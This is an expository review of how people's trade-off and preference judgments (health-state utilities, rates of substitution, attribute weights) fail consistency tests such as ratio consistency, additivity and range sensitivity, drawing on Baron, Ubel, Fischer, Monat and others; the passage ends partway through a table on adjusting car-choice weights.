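# Internal consistency of human preference judgments: range effects, magnitude effects and learning values from people

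## What a trade-off judgment measures and when answers agree

A trade-off judgment is a person's answer to how much of one good thing is worth how much of another, such as dollars against hours, length of life against health, or fewer road deaths against more expensive cars. Researchers often find that one person's answers contradict each other. Suppose someone says that blindness in one eye is 20% as bad as total blindness, total blindness is 50% as bad as death, and blindness in one eye is 30% as bad as death. The first two answers imply that blindness in one eye is 10% as bad as death (20% of 50%), but the third answer is three times that.

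Health services use such numbers to decide how to spend money. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new medicines give the National Health Service value for money, and it measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in good health; a year in a state half as good counts as half a QALY. NICE's standard price for a QALY is now £25,000 to £35,000, after the government decided to raise it (NICE, 2026). According to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026), the change took effect on 31 March 2026, and NICE has already recommended two cancer medicines under it. At £30,000 per QALY, sparing one person a year of one-eye blindness is worth £3,000 if the condition is 10% as bad as death, and £9,000 if it is 30% as bad.

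The percentages in such a calculation come from members of the public. Patients fill in a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and a mathematical model known as a value set converts their answers into a single number. NICE's existing value set is based on data from the early 1990s, and in April 2026 NICE opened a consultation on replacing it (NICE, 2026). For the proposed replacement, set out in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewers asked a representative sample of UK adults about 102 health states. They used the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in good health are as good as a longer period in a worse state.

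Safety regulators and environmental agencies need similar numbers, because no market sets a price on a life or an endangered species. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997), a review of the field by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, makes this point with examples that include yearly mammograms for women under 50 and car exhaust inspections. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options that differ in several ways, ask their clients for trade-offs and build a model from the replies. AI developers train models on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better.

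### Intervals and rates of substitution

The questions about blindness require people to compare two utility intervals. A utility interval is the difference in value between two states, such as normal health and blindness. Baron takes utility to be a measure of how far people achieve their goals. He treats it as an interval measure, so differences on the scale can be compared. Temperature in Celsius is also an interval measure. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

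An interval has two ends, but everyday speech tends to leave one out. "Blindness is half as bad as death" means that the interval from normal health to blindness is half the interval from normal health to death. To explain this to respondents, Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, used distances on a map, such as the distance from New York to Paris as a percentage of the distance from Chicago to Moscow. That percentage depends on all four cities, and a judgment about health likewise depends on the states at both ends of both intervals.

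When two attributes have their own units, such as minutes and dollars, a trade-off judgment gives a rate of substitution, which is how much of one attribute makes up for a given change in the other. If a patient would give up either $50 or two hours to get a certain treatment, the patient's time should be worth about $25 an hour. An analyst can then check that figure against the patient's other answers.

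The range of an attribute is the distance between its lowest and highest values among the options shown, and its magnitude is the distance between its highest value and zero. Prices from $20 to $40 have a range of $20 and a magnitude of $40. Adding $100 to every price leaves the range at $20 but raises the magnitude to $140. Widening the original list to run from $2 to $400 raises the range to $398 and the magnitude to $400.

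*Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) gives an example of what should stay the same across such lists. Suppose someone judges that a change from 50 to 100 minutes is worth a change from $20 to $40. They are trading 50 minutes for $20, or $24 an hour, and that rate should hold whether the prices in the session run from $20 to $40 or from $2 to $400. If the rate changes only because the range has changed, that is a range effect. If it changes because of the overall size of the amounts, that is a magnitude effect. The two are easy to confuse because experimenters who widen a range usually raise its top as well.

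### Three requirements

Let A be normal health, B blindness in one eye, C total blindness and D death, in order from best to worst. AB is the utility interval between A and B, and J(AB/AC) is a person's judgment of AB as a share of AC. The formulas below restate those of Baron and Ubel in this shorter notation.

The first requirement is ratio consistency:

J(AB/AC) × J(AC/AD) = J(AB/AD)

If one-eye blindness is some fraction as bad as total blindness, and total blindness is some fraction as bad as death, then multiplying the two fractions should give how bad one-eye blindness is relative to death. The answers at the start of this section are inconsistent, because 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.1 and the direct answer was 0.3.

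The arithmetic doesn't show which answer is wrong. The person could lower the third answer to 10%, or keep it and raise the first to 60%. Changing only the second would mean calling blindness one and a half times as bad as death, which few people would accept. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, explained the problem to respondents from a health insurer's point of view. If a direct answer differed from one calculated from two other answers, the insurer would not know which to use. It also would not always have time to ask everyone about every combination of conditions. In practice, an agency asks for some comparisons and calculates the rest by multiplication, so it can miss a conflict of this kind because it never asks for the calculated answers directly.

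In the extreme case, a respondent says "half" to every question. The first two answers multiply to a quarter, but the third is a half, twice what it should be. People who adjust their answers too little when the question changes make a milder error in the same direction on the direct question. Experiments have found this pattern repeatedly.

The second requirement is additivity:

J(AB/AC) + J(BC/AC) = 1

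The two parts of an interval should add up to the whole. If blindness is 0.3 of the way from normal health to combined blindness and deafness, then going from blindness to the combined condition should be the other 0.7. Judgments are superadditive when the shares add up to more than the whole, as when someone answers 0.4 and 0.8, for a total of 1.2.

Baron and Ubel describe one way a sensible person might end up there. Suppose a condition is roughly half as bad as death. Asked how far it is from normal health, the person starts from normal health, where differences seem large, and says 60% of the distance to death. Asked how far it is from death, the person starts from death and again says 60%. Neither answer looks foolish by itself, but they add up to 120%.

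The third requirement concerns the direction of the comparison:

J(AB/AC) × J(AC/AB) = 1

If one condition is half as bad as another, the second should be twice as bad as the first, so the two ratios should multiply to 1. If a person answers "half as bad" in one direction and "three times as bad" in the other, the product is 1.5. People who lean towards high numbers, whatever the question, will tend to give answers with a product above 1.

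Agreement under reversal is a special case of ratio consistency, if ratio consistency also covers ratios larger than 1. Replacing D with B in the first formula makes the right-hand side AB as a share of itself, which is 1. The reversal check therefore gives no new information about the consistency of a person whose ratios already multiply correctly in both directions.

Additivity is the more demanding test. In its general form, which covers every interval and any choice of unit, it implies ratio consistency under reasonable conditions. The argument, in outline, assumes that equal intervals get equal numbers and larger intervals get larger numbers. If the interval from normal health to death is divided into ten steps of equal value, the ten judged shares must add up to 1, so each is 0.1, and an interval three steps long gets 0.3. Finer steps settle the intervals that fall in between. The person's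 judged ratios therefore match the ratios of the underlying intervals, which always multiply as ratio consistency requires.

The reverse does not hold, and Baron and Ubel prove it with a respondent who reports the square of each true ratio. Suppose one-eye blindness is half as bad as total blindness, and total blindness is half as bad as death. The respondent answers 0.25 to both comparisons. The true ratio of one-eye blindness to death is 0.25, and the respondent answers 0.0625, which is the product of the first two answers, so ratio consistency is perfect. The answers also pass the reversal check, because the respondent says total blindness is 4 times as bad as one-eye blindness (the true ratio is 2), and 0.25 × 4 = 1. But the steps from normal health to one-eye blindness and from there to total blindness are each half of the whole interval, and the respondent rates each at 0.25, so they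 add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

The same problem arises with other powers. A respondent who reports square roots gives each half about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, and still passes both multiplication tests. So an analyst who checks only whether ratios multiply can approve a scale whose spacing is badly distorted. Earlier researchers had checked only ratio consistency for the person trade-off, a common method that asks how many people helped in one way is as good as a given number helped in another. Failing the additivity test on a single set of three states is enough to show that the judgments do not form a utility scale, but passing it covers only those three states.

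### Why the other options should not matter

All three requirements concern answers about the same few states. A separate argument is needed to show that a rate of substitution should not change with the range or magnitude of the options presented. Baron derives this from what utility is supposed to measure, which is how far an outcome achieves a person's goals. That depends on what happens, not on which other options were considered. Someone who drives for an hour to save $20 on a CD player saves the same $20 and loses the same hour whether the most expensive player in the catalogue cost $120 or $400.

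Hours and dollars can still vary in worth. The tenth hour of driving in a day may well be more of a burden than the first, and Baron allows that the value of money need not rise in proportion to its amount. The same sum can also have a different utility in different circumstances, depending on what else the person could spend it on. But a wider spread of prices on a questionnaire changes none of these facts about the person's life, so the worth of a change from 50 to 100 minutes should stay the same.

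Consistency across ranges also matters in practice, because people who commission a survey of values nearly always want to apply the results to amounts other than the ones in the questions. A transport planner can learn very little about a road scheme from a figure of $24 an hour that holds only when the survey lists prices between $20 and $40.

Baron grants two exceptions. First, the other options can change how an outcome feels. Winning $80 may be better when it is the first prize than when the first prize is $160, because in the second case the winner is disappointed. Second, the range can change what a number means. If an examiner grades on a curve, a raw score of 40 can earn a good mark when the scores run from 20 to 50 and a middling one when they run from 0 to 60, so a student who values ten extra points differently in the two cases is not making a mistake.

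Both exceptions are consistent with the underlying principle. Disappointment is part of what happens to the winner, so a full description of the outcome would include it. The exam score only stands in for the mark, and the student needs the range to convert one into the other. But the exceptions show that not every shift in a trade-off is an inconsistency. Before calling a shift a mistake, an experimenter has to make sure that the range gave no information about the outcome, which is easier with minutes and dollars than with test scores.

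The case is less clear when people do not know what a number means. Few buyers of audio equipment know how bad a given level of "total harmonic distortion" is, and their best clue is the spread among the models in the shop, so judging a difference as a proportion of that spread is a reasonable rule of thumb. The problem, in Baron's account, is that people also use this rule for quantities they understand well.

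### Error and bias

People's answers can conflict because of random error or bias. A respondent with a rough idea of how bad blindness is might say 50% today and 45% or 60% tomorrow. Such random errors fall on both sides, so they tend to cancel out when an analyst averages many answers. Baron calls a measure biased if responses fail to change with something that ought to affect them, given the purpose of measuring, or if they change with something that ought not to. Averaging does not remove bias. If a thousand respondents all say "half" to every question, the average answer to every question is also a half, so the averages are as inconsistent as each respondent's answers.

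The difference affects how researchers measure inconsistency. A common measure divides the direct answer by the product of the other two and takes the logarithm, so that perfect agreement scores zero. The answers at the start of this section give a ratio of 3, which is a score of about 0.48 in base-10 logarithms. A second person whose direct answer is a third of the product of the other two scores −0.48. The average of the two scores is zero, which on its own would wrongly suggest that both people were consistent. The average of the absolute scores is still 0.48. Baron reports both averages in one experiment because the signed average shows whether people tend to err in the same direction, while the absolute average includes all inconsistency, shared or not.

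Real groups of respondents can also look consistent on average while most of their members are not. Baron and colleagues asked people to mark health conditions on a line running from no impairment to some worse condition. The signed inconsistency did not differ reliably from zero, yet only 15% of the respondents were perfectly consistent. This result does not rule out bias in the method, since the sample had fewer than 50 people and a further experiment with 60 students, using the same kind of line, found inconsistency that leaned reliably in one direction.

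Consistency checks also miss some biases entirely. The respondent who squares every ratio has a systematic distortion that no multiplication test will reveal, and a person who badly misjudges what it is like to be blind may pass all three tests. Baron and colleagues write, "Internal consistency does not imply validity, but inconsistency implies invalidity." By validity they mean that the numbers honestly express the person's own judgment and behave as a utility scale must. Some psychologists doubt that people have such a settled scale, because they think people construct values as they answer. Baron prefers to treat a person's values as something that measurement can approximate, with errors that better questions may reduce.

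## Choosing how to ask

Someone who thinks blindness is half as bad as being both blind and deaf could express this as a mark on a line, a ratio, a number of patients, a number of weeks or a probability. In experiments, these forms of question produce judgments that differ, sometimes by a factor of more than four. The judgments would agree if people read their answers off a settled scale of value. Since they don't, whoever chooses the question also influences the answer.

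### What each form asks

The table puts this comparison into six forms, adapting questions from Baron and from Baron and colleagues.

| Form | Question | Answer if blindness is half as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Analog scale | Where does blindness go on a line from 0 (no impairment) to 100 (blind and deaf)? | 50 |
| Direct ratio judgment | If the difference between normal health and being blind and deaf is 100, how large is the difference between normal health and blindness? | 50 |
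| Magnitude estimation | Being blind and deaf is how many times as bad as being blind? | 2 |
| Person trade-off | Curing 10 people who are blind and deaf does as much good as curing how many blind people? | 20 |
| Time trade-off | How many weeks of being blind and deaf are as bad as 100 weeks of blindness? | 50 |
| Standard gamble | What chance of 100 weeks of being blind and deaf is as bad as 100 weeks of blindness for certain? | 50% |

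An analog scale or a direct ratio judgment gives the percentage directly. To read it as a share of a utility interval, an analyst must assume that the gaps between people's numbers are proportional to the gaps they see between the conditions. Magnitude estimation uses the milder condition as the standard, so the analyst must invert the answer to get the percentage.

The other three forms ask people to imagine a decision, and each relies on an assumption about something besides health. In the person trade-off, dividing 10 by 20 gives the right share only if respondents add up benefits across people and care only about the total. The time trade-off assumes that every week counts equally, but Baron reports that some respondents discount the distant future and that others ignore how severe a condition is when it lasts only a few months.

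In the standard gamble, health researchers usually offer people a choice between living with a condition for certain and a gamble between normal health and death. The condition's utility is the chance of normal health at which people find the two options equally good. This method assumes that a 50% chance of a bad outcome is half as bad as the outcome itself. But people give extra weight to certainty, and they treat probabilities between 0 and 1 as more alike than they are. A utility measured at one probability may therefore not hold at another.

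All three are kinds of matching, in which a person supplies the number that makes two options equally good. Matching also works for everyday goods. In one of Baron's items, a person plans to buy a $110 CD player at a store an hour away, and states the most time they would spend travelling to get it for $100 instead. An answer of an hour and a half means the person values the extra 30 minutes at $10, or $20 an hour.

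When the person answers in money, the question measures willingness to pay. Economists use it to value public goods, assuming that the amount reflects the benefit to the person paying. But respondents also react to what a thing ought to cost. In an experiment by the economist Richard Thaler that Baron describes, people would pay more for a bottle of beer from a fancy resort hotel than for one from a small shop, although they were going to drink it on the beach either way. People also usually demand more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it, in some studies by several orders of magnitude.

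With holistic ratings, the analyst infers a trade-off from how respondents rate whole options, without asking them to state it. Respondents see a CD player at $100 with 30 minutes' travel, then one at $90 with an hour and a half, and so on, and rate each from 1 (very unlikely to choose) to 9 (very likely). If a $10 discount raises someone's ratings by one point on average and an extra half-hour lowers them by one point, half an hour is worth $10 to that person. This calculation treats equal steps in the ratings as equal steps in value, which Baron accepts as a first approximation. The method also relies on people considering every attribute, but when options have several, people seem to attend to a couple and neglect the rest.

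In a plain choice, people say only which of two options is better, or whether something is worth its price. A single answer shows which option a person values more, but not by how much. If a person agrees to pay $50 for a safety device, the device is worth at least $50 to them, but it might be worth $60 or $600. To estimate the amounts, researchers offer different prices to different people and infer how valuations vary across the group, which takes many more respondents.

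### The same conditions on different scales

In their first experiment, Baron and colleagues gave 20 people, mostly students, several of these forms in one questionnaire. The table shows the average badness of each condition as a share of the badness of being blind and deaf.

| Condition | Analog scale | Person trade-off | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Deaf | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
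| Blind in one eye and deaf in the opposite ear | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Blind in one eye | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Deaf in one ear | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Answers on the analog scale imply that curing 100 people of blindness does as much good as curing 78 people of combined blindness and deafness, while answers from magnitude estimation put the second number at 17. The five conditions ranked in the same order under all three question forms, so an analyst who compared only the rankings would miss this disagreement.

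A second experiment, with 48 people, compared the analog scale and the person trade-off on more equal terms. Each condition had its own line, and respondents also answered a second, reversed set of person trade-offs, in which they said how many people cured of both blindness and deafness would match 100 people cured of blindness alone. Average badness was 0.47 on the analog scale, 0.40 on the reversed person trade-off and 0.35 on the ordinary one. Baron's review of earlier comparisons similarly reports that standard gambles and time trade-offs tended to place conditions further from death than analog scales did.

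One result suggests that the analog scale is the faulty way of asking. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices*, surveyed economics students about health states that included a small cyst on the hand. The cyst was a pea-sized bump that did not affect the use of the hand but caused mild pain about once a month, which an aspirin would remove. On an analog scale from 0 (normal health) to 100 (death), the students rated it at 8, or about one twelfth as bad as death. At £30,000 per QALY, sparing someone the cyst for a year would be worth £2,400.

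Baron and colleagues tested the scale against respondents' own opinions. Before marking the line, people in the first experiment compared becoming deaf when already blind with becoming deaf from normal health. Nineteen of the 20 thought that losing the second sense was worse than losing the first, which is reasonable because sight and hearing can partly substitute for each other. The researchers argue that people who hold this view should place blindness less than halfway along the line. But 19 of the 20 put it at 50 or higher, and 16 of those put it at 60 or higher. At least 18 people therefore held this view and still put blindness at 50 or higher, although the instructions told them to keep the line consistent with their comparisons.

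Strictly, comparing deafness in a sighted person with deafness in a blind person implies only that the scores for blindness and deafness should add up to less than 100. The average scores on that line were 75 and 73, so the scale fails this weaker test too.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the explanation is which condition serves as the standard. Suppose people give numbers that are a fifth too high, whatever the question. Someone who thinks blindness is half as bad as being both blind and deaf will mark 60 on the line instead of 50. Asked for magnitude estimation, the same person will say that being blind and deaf is 2.4 times as bad as being blind, instead of 2, which makes blindness 42% as bad. The same habit raises the first estimate and lowers the second. Person trade-offs show the same effect. Trading 24 blind people for 10 who are blind and deaf gives 42%, while the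 reversed question, with 60 people who are blind and deaf for 100 who are blind, gives 60%.

The scales have no upper limit but stop at zero, which may contribute to this habit. Baron and colleagues suggest that people giving numbers below the standard may not want to get too close to zero.

This cannot explain everything, because the reversed person trade-off and the analog scale have the same standard and both run from 0 to 100. Reversing the question accounts for the increase from 0.35 to 0.40, but something else must account for the larger increase from 0.40 to 0.47. People may judge distance from normal health with diminishing sensitivity, so that the first steps into illness take up too much of the scale. Baron and colleagues doubt that this is a complete explanation either, since Ubel and colleagues also got high scores when death was the implied starting point.

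Concerns about fairness could make answers to person trade-offs differ from answers to the other forms. A respondent who wants all patients to have an equal chance of treatment will match 10 people with 10, whatever their conditions, which makes the conditions look equally bad. A respondent who wants to treat the sickest first will demand a huge number of milder cases, which makes the milder condition look trivial. Point of view affected the answers in a study that Baron reviews. People who answered as patients choosing a hospital favoured treating the sicker first, regardless of how much treatment would help, while people who answered as policy makers took the improvement into account.

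Baron and colleagues tested how firmly people held such views by repeating each person trade-off straight after a magnitude estimation question about the same two conditions. Nine of the 20 people now gave trade-off answers that matched their magnitude estimates but differed from their original trade-offs. The researchers counted 14 people who seemed to accept that the two questions were equivalent, and four who resisted the idea. The average badness of blindness on the person trade-off fell from 0.38 to 0.26. This suggests that most of these people's first answers were not strong moral commitments.

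Baron and Ubel found even closer agreement when they mixed person trade-offs and direct ratio judgments at random for 114 people. Paralysis of the legs and blindness, taken together, came out 47% as bad as death by direct judgment and 49% by person trade-off. A few respondents still seemed to follow a rule of equal treatment. They judged saving the life of someone who is paralysed or blind equal to saving the life of someone in normal health in 20% of person trade-offs and 10% of direct judgments. The person trade-off result is consistent with a concern for fairness between patients, but that concern is a harder explanation to apply to direct judgments, which involve no choice about whom to treat.

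### The attribute people answer in

Anyone who uses matching has to decide which attribute the answer should be in. If $20 is worth half an hour, half an hour is worth $20, so the decision should make no difference. But Baron's CD-player shoppers would pay only about $16 to cut an hour from their trip, and would travel only about 30 minutes longer to save $20. The first answer values their time at $16 an hour and the second at about $40. (Baron's text describes the direction the other way round, but these are the figures in his table of results.)

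In both questions people stated the most they would give up, so they may have been reluctant to part with whatever the question asked for. Delquié (1993), in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes*, controlled for framing and still found that trading X for Y gives a different result from trading Y for X. The data fitted the compatibility principle, which holds that people give an attribute more weight when they state their answer in terms of it.

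Researchers can also test for this bias with a round trip, in which a person adjusts one attribute to make two options equally attractive, then starts from that answer and adjusts the other attribute back. The person should arrive at the original number. *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* found that people miss it in a systematic direction. The gap was larger when people had to make up for a larger advantage or disadvantage, and when both steps asked for a worsening instead of an improvement. Delquié later proposed bidimensional matching, a procedure meant to reduce the bias, in *Bi-Matching* (1997).

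Decision analysts meet a similar problem when they derive attribute weights, which measure how much each attribute's full range counts in an overall score. In the usual trade-off procedure, the analyst compares every attribute with one reference attribute. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested whether the choice of reference matters. They asked 336 people in six European countries about apartments that differed in monthly rent (€600 to €1,500), distance to work (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 m).

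One participant ranked rent first and the shops last. With rent as the reference, this person said cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 was as good as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000. With the shops as the reference, the person said bringing the shops from 500 m away to 100 m was as good as cutting the commute from 15 km to 10. Both calculations also used a third answer, in which the person matched the shops with a rent cut to €1,200. The commute had 42% of the weight of rent when rent was the reference and 50% when the shops were.

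Across all participants, the middle attribute's average weight rose by more than a fifth, from 0.272 to 0.331, when the reference was the least important attribute instead of the most important one. The same change lowered the most important attribute's weight from 0.592 to 0.553 and the least important one's from 0.135 to 0.116. Sun and colleagues attribute this to anchoring: people start from the worst level of the attribute they are adjusting and stop too soon. When they adjust rent, a small rent cut then seems to match the full improvement in the commute, so the commute looks unimportant. The commute looks important when they adjust it instead, because a small improvement in it seems to match the full improvement in the shops. Delquié's compatibility principle predicts the same shifts, because in each case the attribute that gains weight is the one people answer in. The experiment does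 not separate the two explanations.

The differences were large enough to change decisions. When Sun and colleagues used the weights to rank random sets of five apartments, the rankings from the two versions had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. This means the two versions ordered roughly three in every twenty pairs of apartments differently.

Using both references and fitting the weights as closely as possible to all the answers gave the middle attribute a weight of 0.299. The resulting rankings agreed better with each single-reference version (0.81 and 0.87) than those versions agreed with each other. A compromise between two sets of answers tends to fall between them, so this is good evidence that the method depends less on the arbitrary choice of reference, but weaker evidence that its weights are right. Using both references also means that a person has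 to answer 17 questions instead of 9 when there are ten attributes.

### What speaks for each form

The analog scale is easy to use and agrees with health questionnaires better than other forms. Baron and colleagues point out that such agreement requires only the right order, and their respondents got the order right but probably gave numbers that were too high. They also found that the analog scale and the person trade-off agreed more closely after training in consistency. Magnitude estimation is useful mainly as a check on the analog scale, because respondents judge the same ratio from the other end.

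Supporters of the person trade-off value it because it resembles the decisions a health service must make, and they think the answers should partly reflect concern for fairness. For an analyst who wants to know only how bad a condition is, that concern is a source of error. Ubel and colleagues concluded that person trade-offs could not replace established methods until researchers found ways to make the answers acceptably consistent.

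*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* compared four methods by having 200 people weigh the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. The trade-off method was the least internally consistent. Pricing out, which puts a money value on each attribute, disagreed most with the other methods but came closest to the weights given by managers at the US Department of Energy. This match is only limited evidence for pricing out, because the managers may have had biases of their own. The study recommends using the trade-off and pricing-out methods together, with careful interactive questioning to make the trade-offs more consistent.

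A panel convened by a US government agency in 1993 recommended plain choice for valuing environmental goods, partly because people are used to deciding whether to buy at a stated price. Baron replies that a familiar question is not necessarily valid. In an experiment he describes, people chose the safety programme that saved more lives over a cheaper one, but many would not accept its cost when asked to name the price that made the two programmes equal.

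Irrelevant options can also sway choices. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) asked 2,007 laypeople and 1,256 clinicians which patient should receive a scarce treatment. Adding a third patient, who logically should not get it, could shift the choice between the first two. Participants' choices also conflicted with general rationing policies they endorsed.

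Having people rate options one at a time avoids direct competition between the options, but it can reverse the preference people show when they see them together. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment about settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the respondent $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the second as more acceptable. Hsee and colleagues argue that attributes that are hard to judge without a comparison count for little when an option appears alone.

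Baron thinks direct judgments of intervals are the most promising method because they don't involve risk, waiting or rationing. These judgments are still sensitive to wording. He cites a study by Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman in which three people carry a heavy suitcase for 200, 550 and 900 yards. Most respondents said that the second person's discomfort was closer to the third's than to the first's, which implies that discomfort rose less between 550 and 900 yards than between 200 and 550. But when asked which stretch of the walk would cause more discomfort, most of the same respondents chose the one from 550 to 900 yards.

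Baron advises stating both ends of every interval, including the starting point of normal health, which everyday speech leaves out. He draws on experiments by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who found that people asked for the ratio of two things tend to base their answers on the difference between them instead. When the question names four points and asks for the ratio of two differences, people do base their answers on that ratio. But when Baron and Ubel named all the end points in every question, their respondents' ratios still did not multiply as they should.

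## Asking how important each attribute is

Comparing intervals is hard, and many decision analysts instead ask the easier-sounding question of how important each attribute is. Someone looking for a flat might say that rent is twice as important as distance from work. The analyst turns such answers into attribute weights and uses them to score every flat on the list. But a question about importance leaves out how far apart the rents on the list are, which could be $20 or $700.

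### Why a weight depends on the range

The usual score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the option's score on one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The formula assumes that the value of an improvement on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others, so it would not suit someone who cares about a short commute only if the flat is too small to work in.

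Rents and distances come in different units, so analysts usually rescale each attribute, giving 0 to the worst level on the list and 100 to the best. But rescaling hides how much the options differ. The most expensive flat scores 0 and the cheapest 100 whether their rents are $20 apart or $700 apart, so the weight has to account for the size of the difference.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, explain this with a person who thinks a $20 cut in rent is as good as living 10 miles closer to work. Suppose the rents on the list span $200, the distances span 20 miles, and each dollar counts as much as any other dollar and each mile as much as any other mile. On 100-point scales, $20 is then 10 points for rent and 10 miles is 50 points for distance, so rent must have five times the weight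 of distance for the two to count equally. If the distances span only 10 miles, the same 10 miles is 100 points, and rent must have ten times the weight, even though the person feels the same about rent and distance as before.

An attribute's weight should grow in proportion to its range. If an attribute has weight w and range r, each unit of it (each dollar, say) adds w/r of the full scale to the total score. The rate of substitution between two attributes is the ratio of their w/r values, and it should stay the same when the list of options changes. If r doubles, w must also double to keep w/r the same. The analyst therefore doubles the weight, then divides all the weights by their new total so that they add up to 1. With two attributes at 0.5 each, doubling the range of one gives 1.0 and 0.5, which become 0.67 and 0.33. If some dollars matter more than others, the weight should grow with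 the range in value instead of the range in dollars.

### How far people adjust their weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people follow this rule in a very simple problem. Psychology students saw three cars that differed only in heaviness and gas mileage, which ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. The researchers said they considered mileage twice as important as heaviness, which gives weights of 0.667 and 0.333. Then they asked the students to imagine that someone had found a way to double every car's mileage. The range was now 20 to 60, so mileage should have become four times as important as heaviness, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

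Of the 34 students who had to say whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave exactly the right answer. The researchers told another group that the weights should change and asked for the new ratio. This group did worse, with only seven moving the weight in the right direction and 14 moving it in the wrong one. The researchers suspect that their wording confused people.

In a more realistic experiment, 20 students weighed six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant. They then repeated both tasks after the researchers changed the range of one attribute. The instructions told them to take ranges into account. Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five did not change. Only one was correct. Most of the required changes were small, so ordinary carelessness could have obscured them. In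 37 of the 40 cases, the students' revised weights still led to the same best option as the correct weights.

Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber later devised a measure of such failures, the range sensitivity index. It is the adjustment that people make as a share of the adjustment required. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

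index = (q_new − q_old) / (q_required − q_old), where q = w / (1 − w)

Here q is the attribute's weight divided by the combined weight of the others. When only one attribute's range changes, its q should change in proportion to the range. In the mileage problem, q should rise from 2 (0.667 divided by 0.333) to 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). A student who raised the weight to 0.75 would have a q of 3 and an index of 0.5. The 24 students who changed nothing have an index of 0, and anyone who moved the weight the wrong way has a negative index.

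According to Monat's literature survey, the index in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Their paper, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), compared weights estimated by regression with weights people stated directly as ratios of importance. People adjusted too little under both methods, but the shortfall was smaller with regression. Monat also cites a later study by Gedenk and Sattler with almost the same results, from 0.07 to 0.73 and again a mean of 0.34.

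The wide spread suggests that the form of the question matters. Fischer (1995) tested three forms in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. The first was the plain question about importance. The second was swing weighting, in which people imagine an option with the worst level of every attribute and say which attribute they would raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and people rate the other swings relative to it. The third was the trade-off method, a kind of matching.

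Monat reports that the index in Fischer's experiments was 0.12 for direct importance, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that the more a question makes people compare differences in value across attributes, the more their weights respond to the range. A question about importance includes no levels, so people can answer it without looking at the options, while a swing question includes the worst and best level of each attribute.

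*An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) added the analytic hierarchy process to the comparison. In this widely used method, people compare attributes two at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other. Lin used a bottom-up version, in which people evaluate the options before weighing the attributes, hoping that they would then have the ranges in mind. The resulting weights were still significantly less sensitive to range than swing or trade-off weights, as were direct ratio weights. This fits Fischer's explanation, since seeing the range did not help much when the question was still about importance in general.

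However, an answer that stays constant when the range changes is sometimes correct. Monat's list of failures includes experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991) in which the range had no effect, but those experiments measured rates of substitution, which should not depend on the range.

### When partial adjustment picks the wrong car

Monat uses a choice between three cars to show how much damage a poor adjustment can do. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other attributes 0.1 each. The table lists each car's attributes, with scores rescaled to 0–10 in brackets.

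| Attribute | Weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | $16,100 (0) | $16,000 (5) | $15,900 (10) |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 (10) | 23 (2.5) | 22 (0) |
| Performance, out of 10 | 0.1 | 8 (10) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Style, out of 10 | 0.1 | 7 (10) | 5 (3.33) | 4 (0) |

The Accord is clearly better on everything except price, where it costs $200 more than the Cavalier. Yet the Cavalier wins with 7.0 points, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. (Monat's text gives the Accord 0.3, but the weights and scores in the example add up to 3.0.)

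The weights produce this result because the full weight on price is applied to a range of only $200. With 0.7 spread over $200 and 0.1 spread over three points of performance, a point of performance is worth about $9.50. But a buyer who calls price seven times as important as performance is probably thinking of a much wider range of prices. If that range is $8,000, and performance varies over the full ten points, the same weights make a point of performance worth about $114.

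Monat corrects each weight by multiplying it by the share of the attribute's wider range that the three cars cover. For price this is $200 out of $8,000, or one fortieth, and for performance it is three points out of ten. After renormalization, the weight of price falls from 0.70 to 0.18. The next table compares the totals with no adjustment, with full adjustment and with an index of 0.62 for price, the figure Fischer found for swing weights.

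| Adjustment | Weight of price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.00 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.94 | 3.47 | 5.07 |
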